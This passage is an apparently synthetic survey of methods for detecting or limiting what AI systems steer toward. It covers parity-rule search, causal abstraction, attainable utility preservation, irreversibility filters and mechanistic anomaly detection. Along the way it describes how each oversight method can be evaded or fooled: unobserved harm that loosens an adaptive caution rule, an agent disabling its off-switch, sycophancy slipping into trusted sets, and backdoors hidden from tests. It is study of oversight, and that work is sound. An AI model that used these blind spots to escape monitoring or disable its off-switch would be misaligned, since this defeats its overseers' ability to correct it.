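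Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. These are good reasons to think that a reasonable pair is complex, but they don't show that anything simpler could generate the same behaviour. If a brain computes something like preferences to reach a decision, the shortest program for its behaviour may contain them. The same reasoning would also be an objection to physics, where "these events happen, in this order" is a degenerate law that fits every observation.

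This reply weakens the conjecture but doesn't deal with the second row. A physicist can ignore the difference between two theories that agree about every possible experiment, but someone who wants to help the chess player has to know whether the player would rather win.

An overseer looking for steering has an easier task, since the player brings about wins in all four rows. The player's behavior would differ between rows only if the planner changed. For example, more training might correct the planner's mistakes, and a player who had wanted to lose all along would then start losing.

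The preference for simplicity has another drawback, because simplicity depends on the language of description. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could devise a language in which the description of any chosen pair is as short as "0". An overseer that prefers targets with short descriptions in its own vocabulary will rightly dismiss the calculator's quantity, but it will also discount a target that involves a concept it lacks.

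### Parity, and what it costs to find

Some targets are hard to find even though they have short descriptions. In a parity rule like the earlier one, for example, a system sets the last switch so that the number of switches that are on is always even. If the rule covers an unknown group among 20 switches, the overseer has more than a million groups to test, and checking a wrong group gives the same result as chance, even if that group is missing only one switch.

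If the rule always holds, linear algebra finds it without trying every group. For example, three switches might give the records 110, 101 and 011, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The first and second records differ in switches 2 and 3. Since the parity did not change, the group must contain both of these switches or neither. The first and third records differ in switches 1 and 3, so the group must also contain both of those or neither. The only non-empty group that fits is all three. For 20 switches, about 30 records are enough. By a new calculation, the chance that they leave the group undetermined is less than 0.1%, and the chance that a rule appears to fit them when none exists is about 0.2%. For 100 switches, about 110 records would be enough, although there are more than 10³⁰ groups.

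The method becomes unreliable if the system sometimes gets the parity wrong. If it gets the parity right in 90% of rounds, only 4% of batches of 30 records contain no error, and one error usually spoils the calculation. With 20 switches, a computer can still test every group. For larger numbers, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reports that it is widely believed no efficient method exists. An algorithm from 2003 is faster than testing every group, but its running time still grows almost exponentially.

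The same work describes a more general obstacle, which is that no efficient technique that relies only on averages over the data can learn parity, even when the data has no errors. Most learning techniques are of this kind, including the covariance search and a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. An overseer who trained a network to find the steered quantity would therefore probably miss a large parity rule as well.

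These results apply to an overseer who only reads records. An overseer who can rerun the system has a much easier job. They could run pairs of rounds that are identical except for switch 7 and check whether the system sets the last switch differently. If the system makes errors in 10% of rounds, its settings will differ in 82% of pairs when switch 7 belongs to the group and in 18% when it doesn't. With 21 pairs for each switch, the majority result would be wrong less than once in 2,000 times. Testing 100 switches this way would take about 2,100 pairs.

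Experiments have limits too. Cryptographic results prove that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant behaviours that no efficient test can detect. A target that arises by accident is less likely to be this well hidden. For example, if gradient descent has trouble finding a large parity rule, training will also have trouble producing a system that follows one.

### Finding any algorithm in any network

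An overseer who has access to the network might hope to settle the matter by finding the computation that does the steering. One standard approach is causal abstraction, the comparison between a detailed model and a coarse one that Jørgensen and colleagues applied to groups of agents. For a neural network, researchers propose an algorithm with some intermediate value and then proceed as follows:

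1. They train a reversible *alignment map* that rewrites the network's internal activity, and assign part of the result to the intermediate value.
2. They run the network on two inputs, copy that part from the second run into the first, translate the activity back, and let the network finish.
3. They check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of matches measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

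Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some map makes the algorithm a perfect description of the network (Theorem 1). The proof makes further assumptions that seem mild for language models. For example, every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and the algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the layers.

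The theorem proves only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe its construction as "extreme overfitting", with no guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. But they also tested learned maps on new cases, and those results are just as troubling. In one task, the model reads a text in which Kristi gives something to Juana, and has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate value, which records the order in which the two names appear. They looked for this value in Pythia, a family of small language models.

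With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, although they had learned nothing. It could also be aligned with the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task. In practice, flexible maps do not always find a match. On an artificial task, one of three algorithms stayed near 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map was still not powerful enough.

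An overseer who searched with maps this flexible could therefore appear to find a plan to raise some quantity in a network that has no plans. A sensible precaution is to repeat the search on an untrained network of the same design and reject any map that does as well there. The overseer could also allow only linear maps, but these can miss a real target because a network may represent some information nonlinearly, as in the earlier example of an hour stored as a position on a circle. Nobody has a principled way to choose between this risk and the risk of false targets from flexible maps, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

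### Chance findings

Long lists of candidates also produce false leads. Suppose a system steers nothing, and an overseer tests all 1,048,575 parity rules on the system's 20 switches. If the overseer accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about 52,000 rules will pass. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each rule has about a 1 in 21 million chance of passing by luck.

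With the correction, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of rules tested. Suppose a system makes one rule hold in 60% of rounds instead of 50%. An overseer who guessed this rule in advance would need about 190 records for an 80% chance of detecting it. An overseer who tested a million rules with the correction would need about 990. The larger search therefore requires only about five times as much data, though far more computation.

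The correction works only if the overseer counts every candidate, including those that a person or a language model quickly rejected. It is often easier to search half of the records and test the best candidate on the other half, or to disturb that candidate and see whether the system restores it.

### Penalizing changes in what is possible

Since no search can rule out every target, some researchers try to limit how much a system can change its environment without identifying its target. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that an action that ruins one goal often ruins many others. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. A system that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified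 it.

Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the system a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. For each of them, Q(s, a) is the most reward the system could go on to collect if it took action a in state s, with later rewards counting slightly less. The penalty for an action compares these amounts with those for doing nothing, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

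The system then maximizes its main reward R minus a scaled penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose a robot could still collect 10, 6 and 4 units of three auxiliary rewards if it did nothing, and 10, 2 and 3 if it took a shortcut through a shelf of vases. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper, the robot loses 0.67 × 5/20 ≈ 0.17 reward by taking the shortcut. It will prefer a detour that leaves the three amounts unchanged unless the shortcut earns at least that much more reward.

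The penalty counts gains as well as losses. A system that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, with auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to every state. They also tested *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalizes an action for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the system had never acted. The table shows which methods achieved the best outcome in each grid.

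| Method | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Rescues a vase and doesn't put it back in danger | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with a model of the grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

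Relative reachability fails the vase test because it compares outcomes with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, in which case the vase would have broken. The system therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward, and puts it back on the conveyor belt to cancel the penalty. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it made the same change and also penalized gains in reachability, so the table mostly compares design choices.

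Attainable utility preservation (AUP) without a model fails to deter an agent from disabling its off-switch, because disabling the switch now is hardly better for the agent than waiting one step and disabling it then. In the paper's illustration, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down gives 250. The version with a model simulates several steps of inaction after each choice, so it applies the larger penalty.

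The experiments used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. If they weren't, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that protected the vase.

### What the designer still has to choose

AUP doesn't require a list of side effects or a guess about the target, but its auxiliary rewards are functions of the state, and someone has to decide what the state contains. If the description of the three switches leaves out C, no auxiliary reward depends directly on whether C is on or off. The latch then incurs no penalty, unless C affects what the system can later do with A and B.

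If the state contains all three switches, a random reward assigns a separate number to each of the eight combinations. A permanent change to "A and B differ", or to the parity of all three, will then affect the attainable rewards even if nobody has thought of these formulas. The same is true of a missing concept, as long as the recorded state determines it. AUP therefore depends less on the choice of variables than goal detection does, though it can still overlook a variable omitted from the state.

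In exchange, AUP covers less. It penalizes changes in ability, so a system can steer a quantity indefinitely with little penalty if it could easily reverse the effect. This is reasonable for a switch, and perhaps for Meta's repeated goodbyes, but less so for a user's opinions, which a designer may wrongly model as easy to change back. AUP also assumes that the system maximizes the reward it is given. A model that learned during training to steer something else might ignore the penalty, unless something outside the model enforces it.

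Relative reachability depends on the state description in a similar way and needs more computation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable one state is from another as the largest attainable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps taken to get there and γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and an unreachable state has 0. The method compares all pairs of states, about a trillion for 20 switches. A more general definition gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but designers must then also choose a measure of similarity.

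### From grids to language-model agents

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scaled AUP to SafeLife, a set of much larger grid puzzles. It used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small network trained to compress each observation into one number while an agent explored at random. Nobody chose what this number stood for, yet AUP reduced side effects and still performed well on the main task. AUP worked poorly with more than two auxiliary rewards, for reasons the paper does not explain, which makes the success of random rewards in the first experiments harder to interpret. According to the paper, an agent may also have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

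Later work has used attainable utility preservation (AUP) as one part of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives so that a higher one always takes priority. In order, they are deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and the task itself.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply an AUP-style penalty from outside the model. An agent proposes several actions, and a set of overseers, which may be smaller language models, score each one. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. A rule then chooses an action by weighing the penalty against the agent's preference, so the agent doesn't have to accept the penalty as its goal. In a modified version of SWE-bench,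 a set of programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them.

Overman and Bayati also adjust the level of caution automatically. After each step,

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where ℓ is the harm observed at that step, α is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. They prove that the average observed harm ends up at or below α, even in an adversarial environment. But the guarantee covers only harm that somebody records. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, every step without observed harm lowers λ by 0.005, so 200 such steps lower it by 1. If an agent does harm that the overseers' measure misses, the rule will gradually give it more freedom. The choice of variables matters here almost as much as in goal detection, although the developer has to recognize harm and not the target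 behind it.

For agents that use software tools, the most practical method derived from these ideas may be checking whether an action can be undone. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats the language model as a controller and the surrounding software as the machine it controls. Its method uses logs of past runs to bound the probability that an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, before its task ends. The bound holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for every controller that the filter admits, so it does not depend on what the model is trying to achieve. The researchers built one filter from a scripted agent's logs and tested it with that agent and three language models.

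Someone still has to say which actions are irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common protocol that lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive but treats the labels only as advice. A list of destructive tools is much shorter than a list of possible targets, and people can usually write it in advance. Such a list does not protect against an agent that does harm through many reversible steps, such as a long series of slightly slanted messages.

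### Flagging unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* monitors how a model arrives at its outputs and raises an alarm when an output has an unusual internal cause, whether or not anyone can describe that cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers it useful for this reason, but adds that current methods identify active features, while this kind of detection requires identifying active mechanisms.

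*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects anomalies with *influence functions*, which estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same weights. The overseer collects trusted cases in which the model is known to behave normally. If a new output depends on weights that the trusted cases hardly use, the detector flags it.

Anomaly detection has had mixed results so far. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained models to behave normally in some situations and abnormally in others, then trained detectors on easy cases and tested them on harder ones. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour very well, particularly in arithmetic, but performance varied widely between models and tasks. The triggers for abnormal behaviour were also simpler than those an overseer is likely to face.

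Rare behaviour makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has an abnormal cause, and a detector catches 90% of such replies while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Then only about one alarm in 110 will be correct. Many of the false alarms will come from unusual but harmless questions.

This method needs no variables that describe the outside world, so in that respect it depends less on the overseer's choices than any method of goal detection. Its weakness is that it can miss behavior already present in the trusted set. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it. Such a model might use a mechanism that no trusted case involves, and a detector could flag it. But GPT-4o's sycophancy affected ordinary conversations, so a trusted set drawn from the model's everyday replies would probably have included it, and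 the detector would have been trained to classify it as normal.
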